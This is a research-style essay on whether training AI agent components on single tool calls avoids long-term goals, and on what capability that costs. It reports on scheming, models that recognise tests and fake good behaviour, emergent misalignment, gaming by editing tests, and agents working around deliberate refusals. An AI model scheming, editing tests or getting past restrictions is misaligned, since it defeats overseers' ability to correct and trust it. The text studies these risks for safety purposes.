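A file-finder usually begins as a general language model. Like persistence, long-term goals could therefore come from the human text it learned to predict in pretraining, before it was scored on any tool calls. Many people write with plans for their careers, children and countries in mind. The model has to represent those plans in some form to predict their writing, but it can do so without adopting them, as a novelist can with a character's plans.

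Predicting the next word also has a longer horizon than it seems to, as Carlsmith (2023) explains in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training so as to gain power later. Current language models can reuse what they compute at one word when they predict later words, so training can favour computations that do little for the next word but help with words further on. This is a weak kind of foresight, since the text is fixed during pretraining and the model can't make later words easier to predict by changing earlier ones. Still, a developer can't call pretraining myopic just because it scores predictions one word at a time.

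Expert traces are a second source. They can include the expert's reasons as well as workarounds, which selection for success can make more common. An engineer might write, "I'll leave a script here, since this customer always comes back." A component that learns to copy this reasoning as well as the call gets direct practice at thinking beyond the current task. Ngo's question to Hubinger applies here too, because the same examples fit both "write what this engineer would write" and "want what this engineer wants." If the component copies only the calls, it gets less evidence about the engineer's long-term goals, because a few thousand file names reveal very little about them.

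Developers may also train a model to have a stable character, for instance by rating single responses for honesty and concern for the user. Caring about a user's welfare includes caring about how the user will be doing next year, so if this training succeeds, the model may have a long-term concern even though training never rewarded it for long-term results.

Carlsmith describes the same mechanism in a business setting. A company that wants a model to maximize profit over a year can't wait a year for each score, so it rewards actions that look likely to raise profit in the long run. If the people giving the scores judge well and are hard to fool, a model that aims at long-term profit could score as well as any other, though the model might instead learn only to impress them. Some traits are less likely to lead to long-term goals. Carlsmith notes that a model could care about whether its answer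 is honest and be indifferent to everything the answer causes. A repair component that cares only about honesty and staying within its instructions has less reason to look ahead than one devoted to the customer's success.

### Choosing between models by later results

A developer can also introduce long horizons after training, by choosing which models to keep. Suppose a developer trains ten file-finders on correctly labelled calls, tries each in the full repair service, and keeps the one that leads to the most repaired bugs. That choice depends on steps after the file-finder's call, even though no training score did.

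In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested what such selection can do. They call an incentive "hidden" if it exists in the environment but the learner doesn't act on it because its training algorithm never takes the benefit into account. They worried that a small change to the algorithm could reveal the incentive, even if the developer didn't change the rewards.

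One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. These are the rewards for each round:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the present round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. With γ set to 0, the agent should consider only the present round and defect. Agents trained by a standard method did so almost without exception.

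Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Each learner was still fully myopic, and selection used only the reward from the final round of each interval. Large populations nevertheless often learned to cooperate. Cooperating improved a learner's later rounds, so learners that happened to cooperate scored well at selection and were copied more often.

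A test without any rounds of play gave the same result. The learner had to predict two random numbers, and the best prediction for both was 0. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became easier to predict next time. Ordinary learners didn't take advantage of this, while large populations under selection often gave up accuracy now to make later predictions easier.

Q-learning, a common algorithm that keeps a running average of the reward for each action, sometimes failed the prisoner's dilemma test without selection, with γ at 0. In three of five runs, the agent went on cooperating about 80–90% of the time. This happens because an agent tends to repeat its previous move, so it mostly cooperates after cooperating and defects after defecting. If three-quarters of its moves repeat the previous one, for example, both actions have an average reward of −0.25, so defecting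 no longer appears better. Q-learning therefore credits cooperating now with benefits that came from earlier cooperation, even though the agent never looks ahead.

This second problem can't arise when a component trains on recorded histories, because its behaviour can't change them. It could arise when a component trains inside a running service. For example, a file-finder that keeps leaving tidy notes would keep starting from well-organized folders, and a crude training algorithm might credit each new note with the benefit of the old ones.

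Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that each learner's investments benefit another. In both small tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its original level, although with ten learners and selection after every round, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. The remedy did not work well in a larger simulation of a news recommender. There, population-based training produced more accurate recommenders, but also changed the simulated users' interests faster and further. The difference appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, so tests of weaker models alone might have made the training look safe.

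These environments are tiny, and the researchers built the temptation into them. Population-based training also selects repeatedly during a run and copies the winners' parameters. Choosing once among ten finished file-finders is a far weaker form of selection, because it can only pick up differences that already exist between them. Carlsmith likewise expects outer rounds of selection to exert much less pressure than the training updates. A developer who wants to rule the problem out can choose between components by their scores on fresh single calls and use whole-service results only to check that the service works. That would give up some performance, and few companies would be happy to choose components without using whole-service results, since those are what their customers care about.

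### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior well outside that task, even if every score and every selection has a short horizon. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews the research on this effect. In 2025, researchers reported that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a smaller dataset) on examples of insecure code could lead it to give broadly misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and social views. In follow-up work, Betley and colleagues distinguished the effect from an ordinary jailbreak, because the model could still refuse directly harmful requests.

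Other researchers produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. They found it in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families of open models. It appeared even when they trained only a rank-1 adapter, about the smallest add-on this kind of fine-tuning allows.

This sort of fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples, so restricting it to single steps doesn't confine what the model learns to the task at hand. The results do not show that the models acquired long-term goals, since giving objectionable answers about power is very different from making a sustained attempt to get it. But training could in principle change a file-finding model in ways that nobody would notice from the file names it returns.

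The data in all these examples was bad in some way, which may be why the effect appeared. A model that learns to give harmful advice could be learning something general about the kind of adviser it is. If so, training on correct tool-call labels should avoid the effect, because learning to name the right file offers no such lesson to generalize. The findings are consistent with this explanation, but confirming it would require a comparison model trained on good answers to the same narrow questions.

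For tool-level training, "correct" would also have to mean more than "works". Insecure code often works, and so do the workarounds that a teacher's reference calls can contain. If a few hundred such calls remain in the training data, the component trains on examples of competent misconduct, which closely resemble the data that produced emergent misalignment. Removing workarounds from reference traces could therefore help prevent broader misalignment, as well as stop the component from learning the workarounds themselves.

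The starting model also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. They could use a model's internal activity on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterward. The fine-tuning also shifted this activity in similar ways on the training prompts and the evaluation questions. When they varied the learning schedule, they found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned. Two companies could therefore train different starting models on identical tool-call data and get components that behave differently outside their jobs.

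### Goals that outlast the training episode

Carlsmith examines how a short horizon in training relates to the horizon of a model's goals, and he separates two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit a developer chooses to call one, such as a game of chess or a single tool call. The incentivized episode is the period over which an action's results can affect the training updates. If training runs from January to the end of June, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months. It may be much shorter, but finding out how much requires a close look at the training process. He uses the prisoner's dilemma experiments as an example of a case where the two episodes differ.

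A model can learn a goal that extends past the end of its training episodes. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect gold coins within ten minutes. It could learn "get coins in the next ten minutes" or "get coins over all time", and both may score equally well. He suggests that goals might lack time limits by default. If a model has five minutes to work on a mathematics problem and learns to want it solved, it may still want that after the five minutes are up. The model might also have learned to measure its budget in words or clicks, and so have no clear sense of calendar time.

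Training discourages a long-term goal whenever pursuing it lowers the model's score. If the model spends its five minutes on a letter urging humanity to solve the problem within a century, it scores nothing, and training makes the letter less likely next time. This is the main reason to expect short-horizon training to keep goals short, but it depends on the model having opportunities to sacrifice score for a long-term goal.

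Tool-level training on recorded histories gives a component almost no chances to sacrifice today's answer for next year's benefit, so it would almost never penalize a component that was willing to. A long-term goal might use a little of the model's capacity, which training would tend to economize on, but this pressure against the goal is weak. Developers could create such chances deliberately. Carlsmith proposes offering a model opportunities to give up reward now for more of what it wants later, and training it not to take them.

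Carlsmith thinks this should happen before a model has situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and how its training works. After that, a model with a long-term goal might decline the trade because it sees that accepting would lead its developers to change it. Its good scores would then be part of a plan to keep its goal and gain power later, which Carlsmith calls scheming. Training would then no longer push against the long-term goal, because the goal would be producing good scores.

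In 2023 he estimated a probability of about 25% that scheming would account for a substantial part of a model's good performance in training. This estimate was for a goal-directed and situationally aware model, somewhat better than humans, trained by standard methods on varied long tasks. He lists shorter tasks among the fairly simple measures that might reduce the risk.

Carlsmith's reasons for thinking that episode length matters are modest. Even a month-long episode gives a model no direct reason to care about the distant future, so the basic argument against such goals applies equally to five-minute and month-long episodes. But a model trained on month-long episodes learns more about distant results and gets practice at reasoning about them, so turning it into a schemer would take fewer further changes. Carlsmith also has an intuition that a model used to caring about a year is more likely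 to extend its concern indefinitely, though he says he can't justify it.

This supports tool-level training for a component that has had little other training. It is less reassuring about a model that first learned to manage long projects through outcome rewards and was then trained on a few thousand single calls. That model would already have habits of long-range thought, and the single calls would give it few occasions to unlearn them.

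Small components have another advantage in this analysis. Carlsmith suspects that scheming takes more organized goal pursuit than many tasks do, because a schemer must connect its present work to a distant aim and be ready to drop that work when a better opportunity comes. He also thinks coding may not require much situational awareness. If a file-finding component can do its job with learned associations between error messages and files, training puts little pressure on it to develop anything more elaborate.

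### Testing a component for long-term goals

A useful test has to make the model give up something now to pursue a long-term goal. Carlsmith suggests experiments on whether models will give up some coins now to get more later, and how this varies with the length of their training episodes. For a file-finder, testers could offer a choice between the best answer to the present bug report and a slightly worse answer that brings a later benefit, such as a stored password that would speed up next week's repairs. They would vary the size of the benefit and how long it takes to arrive, and include cases with no benefit to measure how often the component chooses the worse answer by mistake. A component without long-term goals should choose the worse answer equally often in every case.

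The test would need many trials. If a component never takes the later benefit in 3,000 independent trials, the testers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000 for situations like those they tried. That could still mean hundreds of such choices a day in a service that makes a million calls daily. The research on emergent misalignment also suggests testing the component far outside its job, with open-ended questions and with long tasks that it would never get in the repair service.

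Developers can also test the training process. They could run their whole procedure, including the step where they choose between candidates, on a tiny problem like the prisoner's dilemma of Krueger and colleagues, and see whether the resulting models learn to invest in the future. This would catch a long horizon that selection introduced, which developers couldn't find by inspecting the individual scores.

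A model with long-term goals could recognize any of these tests and behave as if it had no such goals. Carlsmith considers traps that give the model a fake chance to escape or seize control, but a sufficiently capable model may see through them. He also suggests what he calls honest tests, such as credibly giving a model so much freedom in a secure environment that it does better by openly pursuing what it wants than by waiting. Examining the model's internals might also help. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* cites evidence that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model's internal activity, so developers could compare a component before and after its tool-level training.

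Good behaviour in tests is stronger evidence if the component couldn't have faked it. To check this, testers could train a copy of the file-finder to tell real bug reports from invented ones. If the copy still does no better than chance, it's unlikely that the original behaves well only because it recognises the test. A frontier model that does the same job under different instructions would be much more likely to tell the reports apart, so good behaviour in the same tests would be much weaker evidence about its goals.

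## What capability does tool-level training give up?

A component that handles single calls very well can still fail at long jobs, because each call is another chance to go wrong. Suppose each call is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and one wrong call ruins the job. The chance of success over *n* calls is then 0.99^n, which is 93% for the seven-call repair of the date bug, 37% for a job of 100 calls and 5% for one of 300.

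If the model notices and repairs four errors in five, only 0.2% of its calls do lasting damage. The chance of success rises to 0.998^100, or about 82%, over 100 calls and to 55% over 300. A component that never repaired its errors would have to make a fifth as many to do equally well.

Real software repairs take many turns, so even a small error rate per turn could add up. The Kuaishou paper *Klear-AgentForge* reports that Claude Sonnet 4, given a minimal set of tools, solved 64.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and took 79 turns on average. If every turn had to be right, the model would have needed to be roughly 99.5% accurate per turn, so it's more likely that many wrong turns did no harm or that the model corrected them. Better tools also help by making jobs shorter. With an added tool for replacing blocks of text, the average fell to 67 turns and the success rate rose to 67.0%.

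The arithmetic is only a rough guide. Repairs take extra calls, which can go wrong too. Errors also cluster in particular jobs, so more jobs succeed than the formula predicts. For example, a component that misreads one bug report may make errors throughout that job but none in the next nine.

The ability to recover from mistakes is the capability most obviously at risk, because a component trained on recorded histories never practices correcting its own. For example, it might finish training without ever having to deal with a file it broke.

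### Calls that pay off later

Some calls are useful only because they improve later ones. Before writing a patch for the date bug, the repair service could look up the customer's regional settings. Suppose the patch is right 60% of the time without this information and 90% of the time with it. Under an outcome reward, the lookup adds 0.3 to the expected score, so training will tend to reinforce it even if nobody has thought about regional settings.

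Under tool-level training, the lookup gets credit only if the scorer already counts it as a good call. An exact-match rule gives it 0 if the expert went straight to the patch. If the expert did look up the settings, the component learns to copy the call but gets no evidence about when the information is useful. A judge could foresee the benefit and approve the call, although Fan and colleagues' judges had particular trouble with exploratory steps like this one.

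*UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone task that requires this kind of foresight. The agent has to open a picture of a receipt in one app and type the transactions into a new file in another, so it must note the details while the picture is on the screen, several steps before it needs them. A model trained by imitation lost the details and tried to create a file that already existed. A model trained with single-step rewards planned to go to the next app, then ended the task instead. A version trained with a longer horizon retained the date, item and price through all 12 steps. This is a single example chosen to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur.

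The early exit in that example suggests that tool-level training also gives up the ability to judge when to stop. Ending a job is a call like any other, so reference matching penalizes a premature ending no more than a misspelled argument, even though a premature ending makes the whole job fail. A component that wrongly ends the job on 1% of its calls will cut short about a quarter of its 30-call jobs, and it can't repair the mistake because it gets no further turn. This loss is easier to limit than the others because the orchestrator can decide when a job ends, for example by keeping it open until the tests have run.

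### Strategies that nobody would have approved

Outcome rewards can also teach a model strategies that no overseer would have predicted. The usual example is Move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo's estimate was that a human player would have chosen the move about one time in 10,000. Commentators at first suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

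That estimate came from a network trained to predict human moves, so imitation alone would almost never have produced the move. AlphaGo had also learned from outcome rewards, the results of games against itself. Under MONA, a go teacher who thought the move was a mistake would have trained the program not to play it, and only a teacher strong enough to see its value would have approved it.

Whether this loss is serious depends on how reliable the final score is. In go, the rules determine who won, so a surprising move that wins is a good move. In the repair service, the final score may be whether the tests pass. A surprising call that leads to passing tests could be clever diagnosis, such as deliberately breaking one function to see which tests fail, or it could be an edit to the tests. An outcome reward reinforces both, while a cautious reviewer may reject both because it didn't foresee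 either one. A file-finder loses very little from this caution, because the right answer is already on record, but a component that designs whole systems could lose a lot.

### What whole-task rewards add

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, investigated which of these abilities outcome rewards teach. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using GRPO with a reward for the result of the whole task, then compared the trained model with the original.

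Zhu and colleagues could score single actions reliably in two of their tasks. In FrozenLake, the model crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a program, sees the test results and can revise the program, with ten turns in all. They took equal numbers of situations from the middle of each model's attempts, had both models propose 16 next actions each in every situation, and averaged the scores.

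A coding action's score was the share of tests the program passed. For FrozenLake, they calculated Q*, the exact value of a move if the player makes no mistakes afterwards. They then repeated the comparison just after something had gone wrong. In FrozenLake, they made a random move that took the player farther from the goal. In the coding task, they had a smaller model alter the program so that it passed fewer tests.

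| Measure | Coding | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations in which the trained model chose better actions | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Situations after an injected error in which the trained model chose better actions | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Tasks the original model completed after an injected error | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Tasks the trained model completed after an injected error | 38.5% | 51.3% |

Whole-task training therefore made the model slightly worse at ordinary steps and much better at recovering. The trained model also showed little advantage early in a task but did better later. On the tool-calling benchmark BFCL, Zhu and colleagues gave both models 191 histories that contained tool-call errors. The trained model corrected the call on its next turn 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the original. In one case, it removed an argument that the tool didn't support instead of repeating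 the error.

The decline in ordinary steps was gradual. During training on the coding task, the average reward for whole tasks rose by 0.331, while the average score for single actions fell by 0.097. Zhu and colleagues measured the single-action score on a fixed set of 512 situations from the original model's attempts, so the trained model was working from histories unlike its own. The coding score also gives no credit for information a program reveals. A program that the model submits to find out what output a test requires will score badly, even if it leads to the right answer two turns later. Some of the apparent decline may therefore be useful exploration. This explanation works less well for FrozenLake, where the score includes the value of later moves.

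Another of their findings suggests that single calls show little of what whole-task rewards teach. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the original model assigned fairly similar probabilities to its own actions and to those of the trained model. But the trained model's successful attempts, taken as a whole, were far more probable under the trained model than under the original. Training seems to have taught the model to combine fairly ordinary actions into long sequences that the original would seldom complete. A reviewer who scores calls one at a time would have difficulty rewarding such a sequence or noticing a harmful one.

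Zhu and colleagues compared the trained model with the model they started from. They did not include a copy trained only on single calls, so their results show the gain from whole-task rewards but not how much of that gain tool-level training could produce. Such a copy might have done better than the starting model in ordinary situations. It might also have learned some recovery from mistakes if its examples had included them.

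### When turns run short

A model that depends on recovery needs enough turns to recover. Zhu and colleagues varied the number of turns and told the models how many they had left. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which at least one of eight attempts succeeded. "Mixed budgets" is a version of whole-task training that they designed to deal with this problem.

| Task and full budget | Turns allowed | Original | Whole-task training | Mixed budgets |
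|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 10 turns | 25% | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 |
| Coding, 10 turns | 100% | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| FrozenLake, 70 turns | 25% | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 |
| FrozenLake, 70 turns | 100% | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| BFCL, 24 turns | 25% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| BFCL, 24 turns | 100% | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| Database queries, 10 turns | 25% | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 |
| Database queries, 10 turns | 100% | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

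With the full budget, whole-task training helped on all four tasks. With a quarter of that budget, the trained model did no better than the original on any task and clearly worse on coding. The coding tasks could still be solved, because each turn is a complete program and a good enough first program would pass, so the trained model had apparently learned to rely on having more attempts.

This is a real weakness when an agent gets only one attempt. Zhu and colleagues mention financial and database operations, which an agent may be unable to undo. In the repair service, the equivalent would be installing a patch on the customer's live system. A component trained to get single calls right looks well suited to that step, although nobody tested one in this experiment.

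Training with mixed budgets weakens that argument. Each task has a random limit of between 10% and 100% of the usual number of turns, and the model gets no reward unless it succeeds within that limit. A tight limit leaves little room for retries, so the early actions have to be good. During this training, the average score for single actions stayed level or rose slightly, and success with the full budget didn't fall. A developer can therefore make a model more careful at each step while still rewarding only the final result.

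Zhu and colleagues also tried rewarding individual steps. On FrozenLake, rewards based on Q* made performance much steadier across budgets. But Q* contains the value of everything that follows under perfect play, so this result doesn't show that step rewards can replace outcome rewards without any loss. Q* is the ideal approval score in Ngo's argument against myopic training, and a repair service has no way to calculate it.

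A repair service could use a judge to score actions. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate each action from 0 to 10 before the environment carried it out. The judge was given the history and the number of turns left, and its instructions allowed full marks for necessary intermediate steps. This is close to the approval reward that tool-level training would use, but the judge did not provide consistently good supervision, especially on BFCL. This is stronger evidence about the quality of such scores than about short horizons, though a developer who adopts tool-level training has to depend on those scores.

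### Single steps compared with longer stretches

Few studies train the same model on both single steps and longer sequences of steps. *UI-S1* comes closest to a direct comparison. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5VL-7B, an open model that reads screenshots, in several ways on the same set of expert demonstrations.

The single-step reinforcement learning uses reference matching, which gives the model the expert's history and scores whether its next action matches the expert's. In the longer-horizon version, the model works through the recorded job from the beginning, and the history contains its own earlier actions and reasoning. If its action matches the expert's, it gets the next recorded screen. If not, the training software substitutes the expert's action and the job continues. Each step's score also includes a discounted share of the rewards for later matches, and the whole episode gets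 a separate score.

The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen2.5VL-7B. The first four rows are tests on whole tasks, while the last measures single steps.

| Test | Before training | Imitation | Single-step RL | Longer-horizon RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 14.9 | 21.7 | 15.7 | 30.4 |
| AITW-Gen (general phone tasks) | 50.5 | 58.9 | 54.6 | 70.2 |
| AITW-Web (web tasks on a phone) | 28.8 | 28.5 | 19.8 | 36.3 |
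| MiniWob++ (small web tasks) | 54.0 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 57.6 |
| AndroidControl-High (single steps) | 52.7 | 56.1 | 59.0 | 66.8 |

Single-step reinforcement learning raised single-step accuracy by 6.3 points but success on AndroidWorld by only 0.8. On AndroidWorld, it trailed longer-horizon reinforcement learning by 14.7 points. Imitation, which also has a one-step horizon, was the best single-step method there and trailed by 8.7. The longer-horizon model was also better at single steps, so the shorter horizon brought no advantage even on the skill it trained. Prompts also affect AndroidWorld scores, since the untrained model scored 14.9 with the prompt used here and 22.0 in another published result.

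These results don't isolate the effect of the horizon, because the longer-horizon model also trained with its own outputs in the history, which gave it practice at reading its own notes that the single-step model lacked. Lu and colleagues came closer to isolating it in a further experiment that kept the model's own history and varied only γ, the discount on later rewards. Setting γ to 0, so that no later match counted towards a step's return, gave the lowest task success during training. The best value was 0.5.

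With a γ of 0.5, a match three steps ahead counts for one-eighth as much as a match now, and about 94% of the weight falls on the present step and the next three. Apart from the score for the whole episode, much of the benefit may therefore have come from looking only a few steps ahead. If that holds for other kinds of work, a developer could recover some of the lost capability by training with a horizon of three or four calls instead of the whole job. As with MONA's intermediate version, this would also bring back any hack that raises the reward within those few calls.

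The improvement also can't have come from practice at recovering from real mistakes, because the software replaced each wrong action before the model could see its effects. Long-horizon training evidently teaches something besides error recovery, perhaps how to keep track of a task and prepare for its later steps.

*UI-S1* also shows the limits of testing single steps. Across the models that Lu and colleagues compared, accuracy on the AndroidControl single-step test explained about 47% of the variation in AndroidWorld success, while a test in which each model kept its own history explained 93%. Choosing between components by their scores on fresh single calls would keep selection from favoring long horizons, but the component with the best score may well not be the one that repairs the most bugs.

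Splitting a job into separate training examples doesn't seem to do any harm by itself. *STEP* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained another screen-reading model, UI-Tars-DPO-7B, on computer and phone tasks. Treating each attempt as one long example raised the model's AndroidWorld score from 29.7 to 31.0. Splitting attempts into steps and giving each step the credit of its whole attempt brought the score to 34.0. The full method, which learns only from successful attempts and practises more on difficult tasks, brought it to 45.7. The split versions also had a limit of 25 turns on these tasks instead of 20, which may explain part of their advantage.

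Chen and colleagues' methods assign all credit based on how the task ended, so none of them is tool-level training. Their results suggest that a developer can train on short, separate examples without losing capability, provided the scores still carry information about the outcome. Removing that information seems to be what reduces capability.

### Where single-step training is enough

One result, however, suggests that training on single decisions can still produce a model that completes long tasks. In *Training Task Reasoning LLM Agents for Multi-turn Task Planning*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on single decisions from expert plans for Robotouille, a benchmark set in a simulated kitchen. An action earned a reward of 1 if it matched the expert's and 0 otherwise. The model reached a 70% success rate on tasks of more than 30 steps and outperformed larger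 baseline models with up to 14 billion parameters. Those comparisons don't show how the same small model would have performed if trained with whole-task rewards.

Hu and colleagues also prove that better single decisions lead to better results on whole tasks. Let P_t be the probability of completing the task in the fewest possible steps from the situation at step *t*. They show that

P_t = the expected value of r · P_(t+1)

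where r is 1 if the model takes the expert's action and 0 if it doesn't. Because the terms multiply, the result is the same compounding as in the repair example. Over 30 steps, raising accuracy from 98% to 99% per step raises this probability from 55% to 74%.

One wrong action makes r zero, so the theorem counts an attempt that goes wrong and recovers as a failure. It therefore can't show that single-step training preserves recovery. The theorem also assumes that training improves the model's choices in every situation, including those that never appear in the expert's plans, such as the aftermath of the model's own mistakes. This assumption may not hold, since in *UI-S1* single-step reinforcement learning improved accuracy on expert histories but lowered success on AITW-Web by nine points.

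The kitchen also suits single-step training unusually well. Each task has a unique shortest solution, an action always has the same effect in the same situation, and the expert's action is always the best one. If the model chose the right action 98.8% of the time and never recovered from a mistake, it would complete about 70% of 30-step tasks and about 30% of 100-step tasks. High accuracy can make up for missing recovery on moderately long tasks, but this gets harder as tasks get longer.

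Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, found another case where shorter training works well. They compared ordinary single-turn reinforcement learning with three strategies that trained a model over several turns of feedback. The single-turn models did well in both single-turn and multi-turn tests, while multi-turn training made single-turn reasoning significantly worse. Liu and colleagues limit this conclusion to tasks with complete information, where the model has everything it needs from the start. A patch-writer that receives the bug report and the right file is close to that situation, but a model that has to find the file, discover the customer's settings and learn from failed tests starts without some of the information it needs.

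### Is recovery a form of goal pursuit?

A model that breaks a file, notices, and repairs it so that the tests will pass is adapting to an obstacle for the sake of a later result, which is goal pursuit by definition. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, whole-task rewards improved this ability more clearly than any other. If all recovery comes from one general habit of getting past obstacles, safety and capability trade off directly, because the developer would be removing the same habit that raises success on a 100-call job from 37% to 82%.

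But recovery is dangerous mainly when the obstacle is a deliberate restriction, and most of its value comes from fixing ordinary mistakes. Suppose one job in 20 runs into a deliberate restriction, and the component always stops there and reports it. Even if every one of those jobs fails, success on 100-call jobs falls only from 82% to about 78%. Losing the ability to fix mistakes would lower success much more, so a developer has good reason to look for training that preserves that ability while teaching the component to respect restrictions.

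Training on single calls can teach some error recovery. *Klear-AgentForge* put incorrect programs written by a small model into the history with the resulting error messages, had stronger models write corrections, and kept the corrections that passed the tests. A component trained on such an example has to respond to a failure, but its answer is checked immediately and nothing that happens later affects the result. A developer could add examples in which the history ends with a refusal and the correct call is a report to the orchestrator. Training would then reward fixing errors and stopping at restrictions without rewarding completion of the whole job.

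The experiments on recovery fit this idea reasonably well. The errors Zhu and colleagues created were bad moves, damaged programs and failed tool calls, and the trained model's advantage showed up in the very next action. To remove an unsupported argument, for example, the model has to read an error message but doesn't need a plan for the rest of the job. Their tests included no refusals, so they don't show whether the same training also made the model more likely to work around a refusal.

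An error and a restriction can also look identical. "Permission denied" might mean that the component mistyped a path or that the customer has closed the folder. A model that has learned to try another path after a typo may do the same when the folder is closed. OpenAI found probing when tools were missing or broken, which shows that troubleshooting and unwanted behaviour can begin from the same kind of failure. The repair service controls its own tools, so it could help the model tell the two apart by marking every deliberate refusal as one.

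Examples can also cover only the errors that a developer thought of. Suppose training covers half of the errors that occur, and the component repairs four-fifths of those. The rate of lasting errors falls from 1% to 0.6%, and success on a 100-call job rises from 37% to about 55%. Repairing four-fifths of all errors would raise it to 82%. To reach that, the component would need to handle unfamiliar failures, which takes something closer to a general habit of repairing errors. Voting among several components or handing retries to the orchestrator might make up some of the difference.

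Recovering from slow failures is the hardest capability to separate from goal pursuit. A wrong assumption at call 20 might cause no trouble until a test fails at call 90, and the component then has to work out which of 70 earlier calls to reconsider. Scores for single calls give little guidance, because each call may have looked correct when the component made it. To undo an hour of apparently good work, the component has to at least act as if the finished repair matters more than the next approved step. It is hard to train that behaviour without some reward for how the job ends.

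None of these studies measured both error recovery and respect for restrictions in the same models. The injected-error test could measure both if it added matched situations in which the last response is a clear refusal. Developers would run it on a model trained on whole tasks, a copy trained on ordinary single calls, and a copy trained on single calls that include errors and refusals. If the third model repaired nearly as many errors as the first but got around far fewer refusals, most of the apparent trade-off would be avoidable. If it repaired more errors than the second but also got around more refusals, the two abilities would be much harder to separate than the error-message examples suggest.

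## Can short-horizon components be combined to do long tasks, and what then pursues the goal?

A component doesn't have to recover from its own mistakes if the orchestrator can do it instead. In the repair service, the orchestrator could be a short program with a fixed plan: find the file, write a patch, run the tests, and report the result. After each step, the program checks the output, such as whether the named file exists or whether the patch fits the code it is meant to change. If a check fails, the program calls the component again. If these checks catch four in five errors, the service does as well on long jobs as a model that repairs four in five of its own errors, without any component learning to recover from errors.

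Some errors get past any check that a program can run. A patch can fit the code perfectly and still put the month before the day. The orchestrator can then ask several copies of the component the same question and go with the majority. If each copy is right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of three are right is

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 = 0.9997

Having three copies vote on each step raises the chance of success over 100 steps from 37% to about 97%, and over 300 steps from 5% to about 91%. The third copy is needed only when the first two disagree, which happens on about 2% of steps, so the orchestrator makes roughly twice as many calls rather than three times as many.

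This calculation depends on three conditions. First, someone has to know how to divide the job into steps. Second, a program has to be able to tell which answers agree. That is easy with file names and hard with patches, since two correct patches may not share a single line. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) accordingly uses voting only for discrete answers and averages numerical estimates. Third, errors have to be independent, which is the condition language models most clearly fail to meet.

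### Voters that make the same mistake

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs, and answers that might contain a popular misconception. They used the votes to estimate the correlation between voters' underlying judgements, where 0 means that two voters err independently and 1 means that they err together. When they sampled one model several times, the median correlation was 1.00, and a majority vote of three such samples was hardly better than one sample.

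*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which examines voting on competition mathematics, gives a simple formula for what correlated votes are worth:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of attempts and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number can't count as more than 3.3. Telling each voter to use a different problem-solving strategy did not fix this.

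Using different models helps more. For open models from different families, Li and Hai found an average correlation of about 0.6. They also derived the error that remains when the number of voters grows without limit:

remaining error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where p is the accuracy of one voter, ρ is now the correlation between underlying judgements, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.59, unlimited votes reduce an error rate of 20% only to about 14%. They would reduce an error rate of 1% to about 0.12%, which is enough for 88% success over 100 steps. But accurate components may be more correlated than that. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlations among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or an underlying base model.

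A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model taking part. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

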